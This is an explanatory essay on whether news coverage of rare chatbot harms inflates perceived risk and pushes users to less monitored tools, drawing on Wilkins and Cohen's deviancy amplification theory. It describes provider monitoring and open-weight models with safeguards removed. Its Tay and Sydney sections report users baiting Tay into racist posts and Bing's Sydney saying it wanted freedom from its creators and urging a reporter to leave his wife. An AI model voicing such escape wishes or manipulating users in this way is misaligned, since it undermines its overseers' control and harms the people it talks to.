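# Press coverage of rare AI failures: does it make harm look common and push users to less monitored tools?

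## What it takes to know whether an AI failure is rare

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. General-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer questions and help with work, while companion chatbots play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Some users have died or suffered breakdowns after long exchanges with a chatbot, and journalists have covered those cases closely. People dispute whether this coverage makes rare harms seem common, and whether the coverage, or the restrictions that follow it, sends users to services where nobody watches for danger. Together, the two claims resemble the amplification spiral that the criminologist Leslie Wilkins and the sociologist Stanley Cohen described in the 1960s and 1970s, in which the reaction to misconduct produces more misconduct.

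Character.AI, a companion platform, went through something like this sequence. A mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son took his own life, other plaintiffs followed, and news organisations around the world told the boy's story. In October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November (Nolan, *Fortune*, 2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) expected the app to lose about 10% of its 20 million users as a result. Some users looked for replacements, and The Bureau of Investigative Journalism spoke to small developers who were advertising to them for *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). In October 2026, Character.AI entered bankruptcy proceedings and wrote in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if it received no workable bid.

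The story has five steps: an event, a report of it, a belief the public forms, a response by a company or government, and users switching to another service. Each step needs its own evidence, even though telling them together makes each seem to cause the next.

It is a fact that a boy died after months of chatting with a chatbot, but a lawsuit only alleges that the chatbot contributed to his death. For this reason, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 paper on insurance for AI systems, separates alleged harms from realised ones. Press coverage is the easiest part to study, because anyone can count articles. Readers' beliefs are much harder. A count of alarming headlines shows what newspapers printed, but only a survey or an experiment can establish how common the harm then seemed to readers.

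The company's response may have had several causes. In the statement that SiliconANGLE quoted, Character.AI mentioned recent news reports, questions from regulators, and advice from safety experts and parents, and the lawsuits had come first. Press coverage played some part by the company's own account, but the statement doesn't show whether the ban would have come without it. Evidence that users left one service also doesn't show that they switched to another. A teenager who loses Character.AI may move to a less monitored site, move to ChatGPT, or stop using chatbots, and a researcher has to follow the user to find out which.

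### Why news cannot supply a rate

Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot in a year and 1,000 of them come to harm. Journalists learn of 50 of those cases and report them, but they don't report uneventful chats because those aren't news. Every story readers see is then about harm, although only 1 in 100,000 users was harmed. Readers can't tell how rare the harm is because they lack the denominator, the total number of users or conversations.

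The same 50 stories also leave out 950 victims, so a reader can overestimate the danger to a typical user while underestimating how many people were harmed.

In the example, the number of stories is the product of three quantities:

stories = users × rate of harm × share of harms reported

50 = 100,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/20

The reader sees only the 50. If the count rises to 100 the next year, the chatbot may have twice as many users, it may be twice as dangerous, or newsrooms may be twice as interested in it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about every raw count of AI incidents.

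Public databases of AI incidents have the same problem because they draw mostly on news. Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database, which held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote. The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, uses software to sort news articles and held 9,218. Part of that gap arises because the OECD's software groups articles in four-day windows, so a follow-up story a month later can enter as a new event. The researchers searched the OECD monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles on the subject, three individual cases remained.

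The number of articles filed under an incident also does not measure public interest in it. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a single prolific volunteer often supplies most of the articles, and one such volunteer described stopping when new ones added nothing or when time ran out.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it enters a database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise AI as a cause, a record must survive, and the record must reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition. If half of the cases reaching each filter passed it (an invented figure), 1 in 64 would enter the database.

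A sudden death in an English-speaking country, with a chat log and a grieving family, is more likely to be reported than slow harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single reportable event. The databases also over-represent large companies that operate in English, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). This matters for the claim that coverage pushes users to less monitored tools, because a small companion site with no recorded incidents may be safe or may be too obscure for journalists to have examined. Editors may also lose interest as chatbots become ordinary, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* allows for under-reporting that grows over the years.

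Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, collected 71 articles describing 36 cases. Suicide was the outcome in 35 of the 61 articles (57%) for which they could code one. Because this is a share of articles, it doesn't measure how often chatbot users die or how often a chatbot-related crisis ends in death, and the researchers warn against reading it as either rate.

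### Three meanings of "rare"

Even when the denominator is known, people can disagree about whether a harm is rare, because there are at least three ways to measure it. Suppose the invented chatbot's 100 million users each hold 100 conversations a year, and each victim is harmed in one of them. The harm then occurs in 1 in 10 million conversations and affects 1 in 100,000 users, or 1,000 people in total. A company could accurately quote the rate per conversation, while a campaigner could accurately quote the total.

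The same estimate can fairly be described as a rare event or as a large number of people. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI called such conversations extremely rare. The Australian Psychological Society multiplied the weekly share of users by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people. The weekly share is also a poor guide to the share over a year, since different people may be in crisis in different weeks.

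These figures all count people who wrote about suicide, not failures by the chatbot. Many of those people would have been in danger even if they had never used the app. A failure is a bad answer to such a person, so it makes sense to measure failures as a share of the conversations in which somebody was at risk. Bad answers can be common in those conversations even if they are very rare across all conversations.

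Mengesha and colleagues estimated that U.S. conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The failure rate therefore fell from 60% to about 33% while the number of failures grew by 1.6 million, which shows how chatbots could become safer per conversation and still do more harm in total. These numbers are rough because the researchers applied OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and their own model gave a probability of only 58.6% that risk per conversation fell while use rose.

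### What a provider can check

OpenAI could publish such estimates only because it inspects conversations. In a monitored service, the provider checks conversations for danger, acts on what it finds and answers to courts or regulators.

The checking starts with software. In a December 2025 account of its safeguards, Anthropic describes a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations as they happen and flags possible suicidal thoughts, as well as fiction about suicide. OpenAI also uses classifiers, along with lists of blocked terms and tools that match uploads against known harmful files, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

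Checking messages one at a time misses some dangers. A question about medication may look harmless by itself but alarming in light of what the user wrote the day before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the company addresses this with short notes about earlier warning signs, which it keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In its own tests on hard cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm.

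Software also raises false alarms, and these make up a larger share of all alarms when the problem is rare. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Suppose the test catches 99% of the sick and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy. Among a million people, it will flag 99 of the 100 who are sick and 9,999 who are healthy, so only about one flag in a hundred will be right. A raw count of flags would therefore greatly overstate the number of people in danger, and a provider that acted on every flag would mostly trouble people who were fine.

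Companies therefore use human reviewers. OpenAI says its trained staff read a flagged exchange in context and decide whether to dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case up for deeper investigation. If they see an imminent and credible threat to other people, the company notifies the police. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Chatbots show users at risk of self-harm a crisis message. Claude, for instance, displays a banner with helplines for the user's country.

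Sometimes the provider alerts someone close to the user. OpenAI may notify a parent who has linked an account to a teenager's. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional scheme for adults, in which the user names another adult, who must accept within a week. If the software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. Reviewers then aim to assess the case in under an hour, and if they agree, the contact receives a short message without any of the chat. An adult who has named nobody may get only the helpline number, so even in a closely monitored service, detecting a risk does not always lead to another person being alerted.

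Age checks vary just as much. Anthropic asks users to affirm that they are 18 and looks for signs in conversation that they are younger. Character.AI chose to combine its own model with outside verification tools such as Persona, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*.

Law can make some of this mandatory. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain and publish a protocol for suicidal users, and it lets people injured by a violation sue. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The report will not include the number of users, so readers won't be able to calculate a referral rate from the report alone.

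### Tools with weaker checks, or none

Less monitored tools range from large rivals with looser rules to models that run on a user's own computer. A large rival may have a safety team and a legal department but permits more. Small companion sites fall in between, and many check age with a tickbox. Seewa AI, which a developer in Paris built alone in three weeks, had nearly 400 users when The Bureau of Investigative Journalism spoke to him. OpenCharacter, which also began as one man's project, reached 100,000 users by its founder's count and let them plug in models without safety training. When a model runs on the user's own computer, no provider sees the conversation. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found thousands of freely available models from which someone had removed the safeguards, and compressed versions can run on ordinary home hardware.

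These tools should not be ranked by how much the owner can see. Seewa AI told users that their conversations were encrypted and private, but its developer could open every one, and he studied them to understand how users became attached. When people stopped writing, a system he built emailed them a message based on their last conversation. OpenCharacter's founder also read many chats and found them disturbing, but the site collected no data on age, so he could not say whether the people in its sexual role-plays were children. On AICHIKI, a role-play app from Romania, the owner and his wife personally review the content that the app flags, which is at least a form of moderation.

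Being seen does not protect users unless somebody looks for danger, has a procedure for what to do next and faces consequences for ignoring it. Even the smallest site may have a legal duty to protect users, since the California law covers anyone who offers a companion chatbot to a user in the state. But The Bureau of Investigative Journalism concluded that most small companion sites operate with little or no scrutiny.

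This also distorts the statistics. A company's published counts depend partly on how much it spends on detection, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out, so a careful provider can look worse than a careless one. Suppose 1 million of the invented chatbot's 100 million users move to a site that is five times as dangerous and doesn't count harms. The original provider now records 990 harms instead of 1,000, but another 50 people are harmed on the new site. The true total rises to 1,040 while the only published figure falls. Even if the new site counted every harm, a higher rate there could be due as much to its users as to the site, because the people who move may be the ones who were already in the most trouble.

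## 1964 to 2002: Wilkins, Cohen and the amplification spiral

The amplification spiral comes from British criminology. In *Social policy, action, and research* (first published as *Social Deviance*), Wilkins (1964) described a loop that runs from public attitudes through the police and courts to offenders and back again. Deviance means behaviour that breaks a group's rules, whether or not it breaks the law. Wilkins had worked as a statistician at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and borrowed the idea of feedback from cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves.

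The loop has six steps:

1. The public becomes less tolerant of some kind of behaviour.
2. More acts of that kind count as crimes.
3. The police and courts take more action against the people who commit them.
4. Those people lose contact with law-abiding society and come to see themselves as outsiders.
5. They group together and commit more crime.
6. The public becomes less tolerant still, and the loop starts again.

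When more acts count as crimes, the number of crimes rises even if nobody behaves differently. A scuffle outside a dance hall that once would have ended with a warning now leads to an arrest, a court case and perhaps a news story. This is perceived amplification, in which an act seems more common or typical than it is. In behavioural amplification, the reaction leads offenders to do things they would not otherwise have done. Perceived amplification can keep itself going for a while, because a rise in recorded crime may lower tolerance even if behaviour hasn't changed.

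Tolerance depends on what people know about offenders, and most people know little at first hand. Cohen (1972) explains in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* that city life keeps different kinds of people apart, so residents learn about drug users or violent teenagers from newspapers and television, where journalists have already selected and simplified the cases. A reader who knows drug users only from court reports doesn't see them shopping or going to work, as a neighbour would, and may take the worst case for the typical one.

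The loop can stop, because people whom others treat as criminals may ignore them or only pretend to accept the label. The American sociologist Edwin Lemert used the term "secondary deviation" for cases in which a person accepts the label and builds a role around it. Cohen complained that Wilkins had described a sequence without explaining why one step should lead to the next. Cohen suggested that a group is more likely to take on the identity others give it if it is weak and easy to see.

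The sociologist Jock Young supplied some of the missing explanation in 1971, in the first detailed application of the loop. He studied marijuana smokers and the police in Notting Hill, west London. Police officers rarely mixed with drug users, so they relied on the press stereotype, and press coverage also pressured them to act. Their raids and arrests made it harder for users to return to ordinary life. Smokers became more secretive, and smoking mattered more to them because it now set them apart from everyone else. Young called the police "translators of fantasy" because their actions made users more like a stereotype that was false at the start.

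### When a loop grows and when it dies out

According to ShortCutstv's teaching page *deviancy amplification powerpoint*, Wilkins wanted his loop to both describe and predict how crime develops. Prediction requires a number for the strength of the feedback. The following calculation is an illustration, not Wilkins's own.

Suppose that 100 acts would have happened without any reaction, and that each act leads, through the reaction, to g further acts on average. If g is 0.5, the first 100 acts lead to 50 more, those 50 lead to 25, and so on. The total is:

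100 + 100g + 100g² + 100g³ + … = 100 ÷ (1 − g), as long as g is below 1

At g = 0.5, the 100 acts grow to a total of 200, and at g = 0.9 they grow to 1,000. At g = 1, every round is as large as the one before, so the total grows without limit. Above 1, each round is larger than the last. At g = 1.1, the tenth round alone contains about 236 acts.

A loop that dies out can therefore still do a lot of damage. At g = 0.5, misconduct doubles even though each round is half the size of the last, so the end of a panic doesn't prove the reaction was harmless. The total is also very sensitive to g when g is close to 1. Raising g from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total from 500 to 1,000, so a small error in estimating g could lead to a large error in the predicted outcome.

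The value of g depends on every link in the chain. Suppose that half of all acts lead to an arrest, 40% of those arrests leave someone isolated, and each isolated person commits two further acts. Then g is 0.5 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, and 100 acts become about 167. If only 20% of arrests leave someone isolated, g falls to 0.2 and the total to 125. If any link is missing, g is zero and there is no behavioural amplification, even when newspaper coverage is alarming. The value of g also changes over time, because police change their tactics and teenagers get bored.

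### Clacton and the headlines

Cohen applied these ideas to disturbances at English seaside resorts between 1964 and 1966. Newspapers sorted the teenagers involved into Mods, who followed fashion and rode scooters, and Rockers, who wore leather and rode motorcycles. Most members of both groups were working class. Cohen recalled in an interview for VICE's *Mods, Rockers, Folk Devils, Deviants* that he spent his days in the clubs and on the beaches, then changed into a suit to question police and magistrates in the evening.

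The first disturbance took place at Clacton, a small resort on the east coast, over Easter 1964. It was the coldest Easter Sunday for eighty years. Shopkeepers had little trade, and bored teenagers heard rumours that cafés were refusing to serve some of them. A few groups scuffled and threw stones, while others roared up and down on motorcycles and scooters. Some broke windows and wrecked beach huts, and one boy fired a starting pistol into the air. The police had too few officers and no plan for such a crowd.

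On the Monday, every national newspaper except *The Times* ran a leading report. The *Daily Telegraph*'s headline was "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups", and the *Daily Mirror*'s was "Wild Ones Invade Seaside – 97 Arrests". Of the 97, 24 faced charges, and only about a tenth of the Clacton offenders faced a charge involving violence. Other charges included stealing half a pint of petrol and obtaining an ice cream worth seven old pence by fraud. But 23 of the 24 had previous convictions, so the police had not simply mistaken innocent holidaymakers for troublemakers.

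Cohen collected the local authorities' own estimates of the damage at the first four events:

| Resort | Holiday in 1964 | Arrests | Estimated damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clacton | Easter | 97 | £513 |
| Bournemouth | Whitsun | 56 | £100 |
| Brighton | Whitsun | 76 | £400 |
| Margate | Whitsun | 64 | £250 |

The damage at Clacton came to about 47 weeks' take-home pay for the average youth in a survey of the Margate offenders. Cohen accepted that the two days had been unpleasant and sometimes frightening, but the damage was far less than readers would expect from reports of an "orgy of destruction". At Margate, about fifty deckchairs were broken, and the resort's deputy publicity manager said nearly as many were broken on an ordinary holiday weekend.

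### How the reports made the trouble look typical

Cohen found three features in the early coverage, which he called exaggeration and distortion, prediction, and symbolisation.

Newspapers exaggerated partly through words such as "riot", "siege" and "screaming mob", and partly through small reporting habits. A report might mention "boats" when one boat had overturned, or describe the same incident twice so that it looked like two. A Brighton newspaper put the subheading "Violence" over a statement that there had been no violence. The *Daily Express* wrote that the boys had smeared Margate and Brighton "with blood and violence", but Cohen found little more recorded violence at Margate than two stabbings and an assault in which a man landed in a flower bed. The stabbings were serious, but the coverage distorted events by presenting them as typical of the whole crowd. A few days after Clacton,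 an assistant editor of the *Daily Mirror* admitted privately that the affair had been "a little over-reported".

Some claims were false in ways readers could not have detected. Brighton's *Evening Argus* blamed the teenagers for a loss of trade at Whitsun, when visitors hired 8,000 fewer deckchairs than the year before and 1,500 fewer people used the swimming pool. But the temperature had fallen by 14°F, it had rained the night before, and the miniature railway gained 2,000 passengers. Newspapers also reported that a boy at Margate had offered to pay his £75 fine by cheque, which made the offenders look rich. Three days later he admitted that he had no bank account and had never signed a cheque, but someone was still repeating the original story at a conference of magistrates in 1968.

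Prediction was the assumption, in almost every report, that the trouble would happen again. Journalists asked teenagers about their plans for the next holiday and printed their threats. When nothing happened, newspapers reported that too. The *Daily Mirror* ran a report from a peaceful Hastings under the headline "Hastings – Without Them", and in 1966 it described a special patrol in Clacton whose walkie-talkies had helped only two lost little boys. Even these reports that nothing had happened led readers to expect trouble.

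Symbolisation turned names and clothes into signs of danger. The word "Mod", which had described a style of dress, came to suggest a delinquent. A fur-collared anorak or a scooter suggested a Mod, and soon either was enough to arouse hostility without the word. Turner (2024) points out that the first reports from Clacton lumped the teenagers together without identifying specific groups. By Whitsun, newspapers were naming the groups, and one headline read "Charge of the Mods at Margate". Newspapers could then apply the label to unrelated events. A Dublin newspaper ran the headline "Terror Comes to English Resorts. Mutilated Mod Dead In Park" about a man who had been stabbed in Birmingham, far from the sea, before the holiday disturbances began, and whose only link to them was his "mod jacket".

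The misconduct that newspapers reported at the start of this process was not new. Southend's police had called for outside help in 1958 when rival groups fought on the pier, and some disturbances in northern resorts had been worse than the early Mod and Rocker episodes. Cohen thought Clacton became a national story partly because there was little other news that weekend.

In his introduction to the 2002 edition, Cohen described the same process with much rarer and graver events. In 1993, two ten-year-old boys in Liverpool killed two-year-old James Bulger. Very few children kill other children, and the number was not rising, but the murder became a symbol of a generation of violent children and failing families. The judge remarked that violent videos might be part of the explanation, and newspapers fixed on a horror film that one boy's father had rented. Four months later, a senior police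 officer revealed that checks on the homes and rental records had turned up no such film. Cohen noticed a similar change in reports of school shootings in the late 1990s, when journalists called each new case all too familiar even though such cases were still rare.

### Sensitisation

Cohen used the term sensitisation for the way one incident leads people to notice, report and reclassify others. On 20 May 1964, two days after the Margate disturbances, 23 youths appeared in a London court for shouting and pushing one another outside a dance hall. The *Evening News* mentioned their Mod clothes and called them a "Mod crowd". In an ordinary week, police and spectators might have dismissed the incident as horseplay.

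The police were also looking harder. Officers in north London answered a false alarm and remarked that people were "a bit jumpy" after the trouble on the coast. In Skegness, the police sent for reinforcements on a Sunday after the arrest of four youths and a dance-hall fight on the Saturday night. In Blackburn, a police superintendent presenting a case against two youths from a crowd that had flicked rubber bands at passers-by told the court it was an example of behaviour spreading across the country. Some of these incidents were real, and Cohen thought publicity had helped provoke a number of them. But each one now counted towards a national problem, a category that had not existed two months earlier.

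Cohen compared this with outbreaks of mass delusion. In Mattoon, a small American town, a woman had a mild attack of hysteria and believed that a prowler had gassed her. A newspaper reported an "anaesthetic prowler", and within days dozens of people reported an attack or a suspicious figure. The police found nobody. The Mods and Rockers did exist, as Cohen insisted, but reports of them spread in much the same way. In both cases a count of reports would have shown a sharp rise, even though there were no attacks in Mattoon.

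Sensitisation also affected people who had nothing to do with the original trouble. Beatniks, mostly peaceful long-haired drifters, had slept on Brighton's beaches for years, and a few weeks before Clacton the chief constable said they were no nuisance. After Clacton, councillors proposed waking them with searchlights or washing them off the beach with hoses. A camping ground outside Brighton banned all teenage weekend campers. The police mostly resisted the pressure to act against the beatniks, which shows that officials do not always follow the press.

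### Harsher policing and sentencing

Policing soon cost far more than the damage it was meant to prevent. Brighton paid £2,000 in police overtime at Whitsun 1964, five times the cost of that weekend's damage, and £5,600 at Easter 1965. Hastings spent £3,000 in August 1964 to fly in and feed reinforcements. Whether this was excessive depends partly on what would have happened without the extra officers, which the damage figures don't show.

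Police also changed their tactics. They searched teenagers, kept them on one part of a beach, or gave them lifts out of town that they hadn't asked for. Police in Southend confiscated leather belts, and the chief constable there said it was the owners' problem if their trousers fell down. In Brighton, a constable told the court he had ordered some youths out of a bus shelter because he had heard it was a trouble spot. They were only sheltering from the rain, and police arrested one who did not leave quickly enough.

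Cohen's court figures show how quickly sentences could become harsher. At Margate in May 1964, magistrates sent 7 of 46 offenders to a detention centre, a short-term prison for young people, and fined most of the others. At Hastings in August, magistrates sent 26 of 40 defendants to one. Even among the 23 Hastings defendants charged with threatening or abusive behaviour, 15 received this sentence. The two towns had different magistrates and different defendants, so growing alarm may not explain the whole difference.

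Some defendants were punished before any verdict. At Easter 1965, Brighton's magistrates refused bail to almost everyone on principle. Two juveniles spent eleven days in prison before paying fines of £5 each for obstructing the police.

During these months, magistrates drew on the newspapers' portrayal of the offenders, newspapers reported what the magistrates said, and the growing police operation seemed to confirm that the threat was serious. The reaction could keep reinforcing itself even if the teenagers did nothing new.

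### What Cohen could prove

Cohen's evidence that the press exaggerated is strong, because he compared what newspapers printed with arrests, charges, damage and his own observations. His evidence about readers' beliefs is mixed. He questioned 65 people in Brighton and a second group, the Northview sample, which included head teachers, youth workers, employers and magistrates. In the Northview sample, 40.5% said that the media had exaggerated, and another 41.3% blamed publicity for part of what happened. Only six people thought the coverage was accurate. Slightly under half saw the disturbances as a threat or disaster, as the press had presented them. In Brighton, only four of the 65 said that greater violence was something new about the Mods and Rockers.

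These samples were not representative. Many in the Northview group knew about young offenders from their work, and those in Brighton could see the events for themselves. Other people accepted more of the newspapers' account. Cohen also read essays by 25 pupils at a school in the East End of London, who resembled the offenders in age and background. None identified with the Mods or Rockers, and twelve proposed harsh remedies such as tear gas, flogging and fire hoses. They may have been writing to please their teacher. The loop may work even if most of the public doesn't believe the newspapers, as long as police officers, magistrates and politicians act on the alarming version.

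The evidence that coverage amplified the behaviour itself is thinner. Researchers who questioned youths arrested at Margate found that only a quarter admitted going there expecting trouble, but all of them expected it at later gatherings. After the BBC broadcast an interview in which two Rockers promised reinforcements, many more Mods and Rockers arrived. One boy recalled that a cameraman had asked his group to wave, so they ran about with flags and were pleased to see their picture in the paper. Cohen also thought talk of warring gangs had turned a loose difference in style into a real rivalry. The crowds' main enemy was at first Clacton itself, with its bad weather and closed cafés, then the Rockers, and finally the police.

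Other evidence counts against the amplification spiral. When the Margate youths explained where they got the idea of going, 82.3% mentioned friends, 2.9% newspapers and 2.9% television. Publicity may still have reached them through those friends, but the answers do not show that it did. Intimidation was also lower in 1965 and 1966 than in 1964, despite two years of coverage and heavy policing.

Arrest figures can't resolve the question. Arrests in Brighton rose by almost half, from 76 at Whitsun 1964 to more than 110 at Easter 1965, while police overtime spending nearly tripled. Most of the 1965 charges were for obstructing the police or for threatening behaviour, offences that depend heavily on an officer's judgement and that the police presence may have provoked. Very few involved damage or violence, and the only charge of carrying an offensive weapon was for a steel-toothed comb. The extra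 arrests could reflect more misconduct, more police or a lower threshold for arrest.

Cohen acknowledged this gap in 1972, writing that he had concentrated on the reaction and had not set out to demonstrate its effects conclusively. Thirty years later, he called the connection between moral panics and the conduct of folk devils the book's "weakest link" and described media-induced amplification as a thin idea. He was more confident that a panic creates folk devils by applying the label to more people and acts, which changes how they are classified rather than how people behave.

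His 2002 introduction also mentions a danger that Wilkins's loop does not include. In July 2000, after the murder of eight-year-old Sarah Payne, the *News of the World* began publishing the names, photographs and addresses of 79 convicted sex offenders. Crowds of up to 300 people marched on the homes of suspected offenders near Portsmouth every night for a week. One worry was that the campaign would drive offenders whom the authorities were monitoring into hiding. Children could then be in more danger even if no offender's intentions changed, because offenders would be less closely watched. Cohen gives no count of offenders who disappeared, but this case is closer than Clacton to the fear that chatbot users will leave monitored services.

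### Criticisms and replies

In 1994, the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed five criteria for a moral panic. People must be concerned about a threat and hostile towards those they hold responsible. There must be wide, though not necessarily universal, agreement that the threat is serious. The concern must be out of proportion to the harm, and it must be volatile, erupting and fading suddenly. The seaside disturbances easily meet most of these criteria, but Cohen's surveys cast some doubt on how far people agreed.

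Disproportion has caused the most argument. The criminologist P. A. J. Waddington objected in 1986 that nobody can call a reaction disproportionate without a standard for what would be proportionate. If robberies rise by a tenth, for example, no formula determines how much longer sentences should be, or whether they should be longer at all. Waddington was criticising work on Britain's 1970s alarm over street robbery, and he regarded "moral panic" more as a term for attacking opponents than as a tool of analysis.

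Cohen accepted some of the criticism, agreeing that researchers had no common measure for fear, symbolism and moral outrage, and that liberals mostly used the term against conservative causes. But he thought that many factual claims could still be tested. He argued that if checks show that about 200 people a year make false asylum claims, it is an exaggeration to say that they are flooding the country. This seems right for factual claims. Damage of £513 is enough to show that a report of a wrecked town is false, but it can't determine how severely a court should punish someone for breaking a window.

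A different objection is that the theory makes both folk devils and audiences too passive. In 1995, Angela McRobbie and Sarah Thornton argued that the media had become too varied to fit Cohen's picture of a united press confronting a silent group. People the newspapers condemned could now answer through pressure groups and their own publications. Journalists, politicians and businesses also knew how panics worked and used them routinely. ShortCutstv's *Deviancy Amplification*, a set of teaching notes, concludes that a spiral does not occur if the audience refuses to accept the panic.

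Cohen agreed that the theory needed updating, but he denied that panics had become everyday events, since the Bulger murder was neither routine nor familiar. He also gave the police as an example of a folk devil with the power to answer back. In 1993 a group of white youths murdered Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager in London, and an official inquiry later condemned the police for institutional racism. No full moral panic followed. Cohen thought the police made a poor target because they could deny or play down the charges and sympathetic newspapers defended them. He concluded that a panic works best against people who have little power and poor access to the media.

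Punishment may also deter. In the calculation above, g is a net figure, so it can be negative. If each act provokes 0.3 further acts but the resulting arrests prevent 0.5, g is −0.2 and the total is about 83, fewer than the 100 acts expected without any reaction. The seaside disturbances declined in 1966, after two years of heavy policing. Deterrence would explain that, but so would boredom or a change in fashion. Officials at the time took quiet weekends as proof that harsh sentences worked and any trouble as a reason for harsher ones, so nothing could count against their view. Supporters of the spiral theory make the opposite mistake if they attribute every new disturbance to the reaction.

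Cohen's last qualification was that societies also react too little. Staff and officials in British children's homes had disbelieved or covered up serious abuse for years, and the press showed little lasting interest in distant massacres. In 2002, Cohen suggested that campaigners might deliberately recreate the conditions of the Mods and Rockers panic to make people face mass atrocities. He later said in the VICE interview that there are good moral panics as well as bad ones. Someone who calls a reaction a moral panic therefore still has to examine the harm, because the same newspapers can exaggerate one danger and neglect another.

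### Two theories that need no folk devil

Two later theories explain how a danger can come to seem larger than it is even when the public has no group of offenders to condemn. Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed the first, "social amplification of risk", in 1988. As news of an accident or hazard passes through scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaigners and ordinary conversation, people may strengthen or weaken the message by choosing what to repeat and how to interpret it. Their responses can then affect many others besides the original victims. After one company's accident, for example, customers may avoid the whole industry, and a government may impose rules on firms that had no part in it. Because people can also weaken a message, the theory covers neglected dangers as well as exaggerated ones.

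Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein published the second theory in 1999. They began with the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A vivid story makes a danger easier to recall, so people talk about it more, which makes it easier for others to recall too. Kuran and Sunstein called this an availability cascade. Some people join in because they assume so many others must know something. Others have doubts but keep quiet because they don't want to look callous or foolish. Activists, companies and politicians can start a cascade on purpose by publicising well-chosen cases. One of their examples was the alarm over Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State that stood on buried chemical waste.

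Both theories fit cases in which the feared thing is a chemical or a machine, which cannot resent a label or seek out other outcasts. They can explain why the public overestimates a danger and why governments then restrict it. But they do not by themselves predict that the danger will grow, which requires someone to respond to the alarm or the restriction by doing something more dangerous than before.

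## 2016 to 2023: The first publicised chatbot failures and the first bans

Companies and governments restricted chatbots in response to bad publicity years before the deaths that later dominated the news. Microsoft's Tay in 2016, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot and the companion chatbot Replika in early 2023, all drew reports of offensive, disturbing or sexual messages, and restrictions soon followed. These three cases at least begin like an amplification spiral. Italy blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023 mainly on data-protection grounds, rather than because of reports that it had harmed someone, so that case does not begin the same way.

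### Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It imitated a young American woman and picked up language from the people who wrote to it. Within hours, some users got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, in some cases by telling it to repeat their words. News organisations around the world reprinted the worst examples. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day, apologised, and blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users.

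Tay's messages were real and public, so journalists had no need to exaggerate them. But they were poor evidence of what Tay would have written to an ordinary user, since many were prompted by people trying to get the worst answer they could. Tay's withdrawal is also weak evidence about switching to less monitored tools, because its users lost a novelty that had existed for less than a day and could carry on using Twitter.

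### Sydney and the chatbots that came later

In early 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Kevin Roose, a technology reporter for the *New York Times*, tested it for two hours. Krueger and Osler (2025), in *AI Gossip*, recount that the chatbot was useful at first for summarising news and planning holidays. Then, using the name Sydney, it wrote about hacking computers and spreading misinformation, said it wanted to be free of its creators, declared its love for Roose and urged him to leave his wife.

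Roose's article went viral that February, and Microsoft soon added safeguards and severely limited what the chatbot could do. The timing suggests that publicity mattered, although Microsoft might have acted on such a transcript even if it had not been published. Readers knew what had happened in one very long conversation with a reporter who was testing the system, but not how often anything similar happened in ordinary searches, such as for a restaurant.

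The story then seems to have affected other chatbots. Friends and readers sent Roose screenshots of unusually hostile answers to questions about him, some from chatbots with no connection to Bing. An answer from Google's Gemini criticised his "focus on sensationalism". Meta's Llama 3 produced several paragraphs about his failings, including an accusation that he had manipulated Sydney, and ended with "I hate Kevin Roose".

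The likely explanation is that AI companies collected what people wrote online about Sydney, and new models trained on that text learned to associate Roose's name with a chatbot's downfall. A question about him would then have brought out the association. If so, this is a kind of behavioural amplification, because coverage of one chatbot's strange behaviour led other chatbots to behave strangely. The offenders in Wilkins's loop come to see themselves as outsiders, but a language model can be affected just by learning which words tend to go together.

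The hostile answers are better documented than their cause. Krueger and Osler take both from an article Roose published in 2024, and they say only that AI researchers, including some who had worked on Bing, thought the hostility likely came from training data. The screenshots came from people who had found something worth sending, so they can't show how often a chatbot insulted Roose. Krueger and Osler add that, as far as they know, the chatbots weren't repeating accusations people had already made, but that is hard to establish for such a widely discussed story.

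A stronger test would train the same model with and without the Sydney coverage, then ask each version many times about Roose and other reporters. Even if the coverage changed the answers, that would not show that the loop keeps growing. Roose's 2024 article put more text about hostile chatbots online, but it isn't known whether later models learned from it.

### Replika

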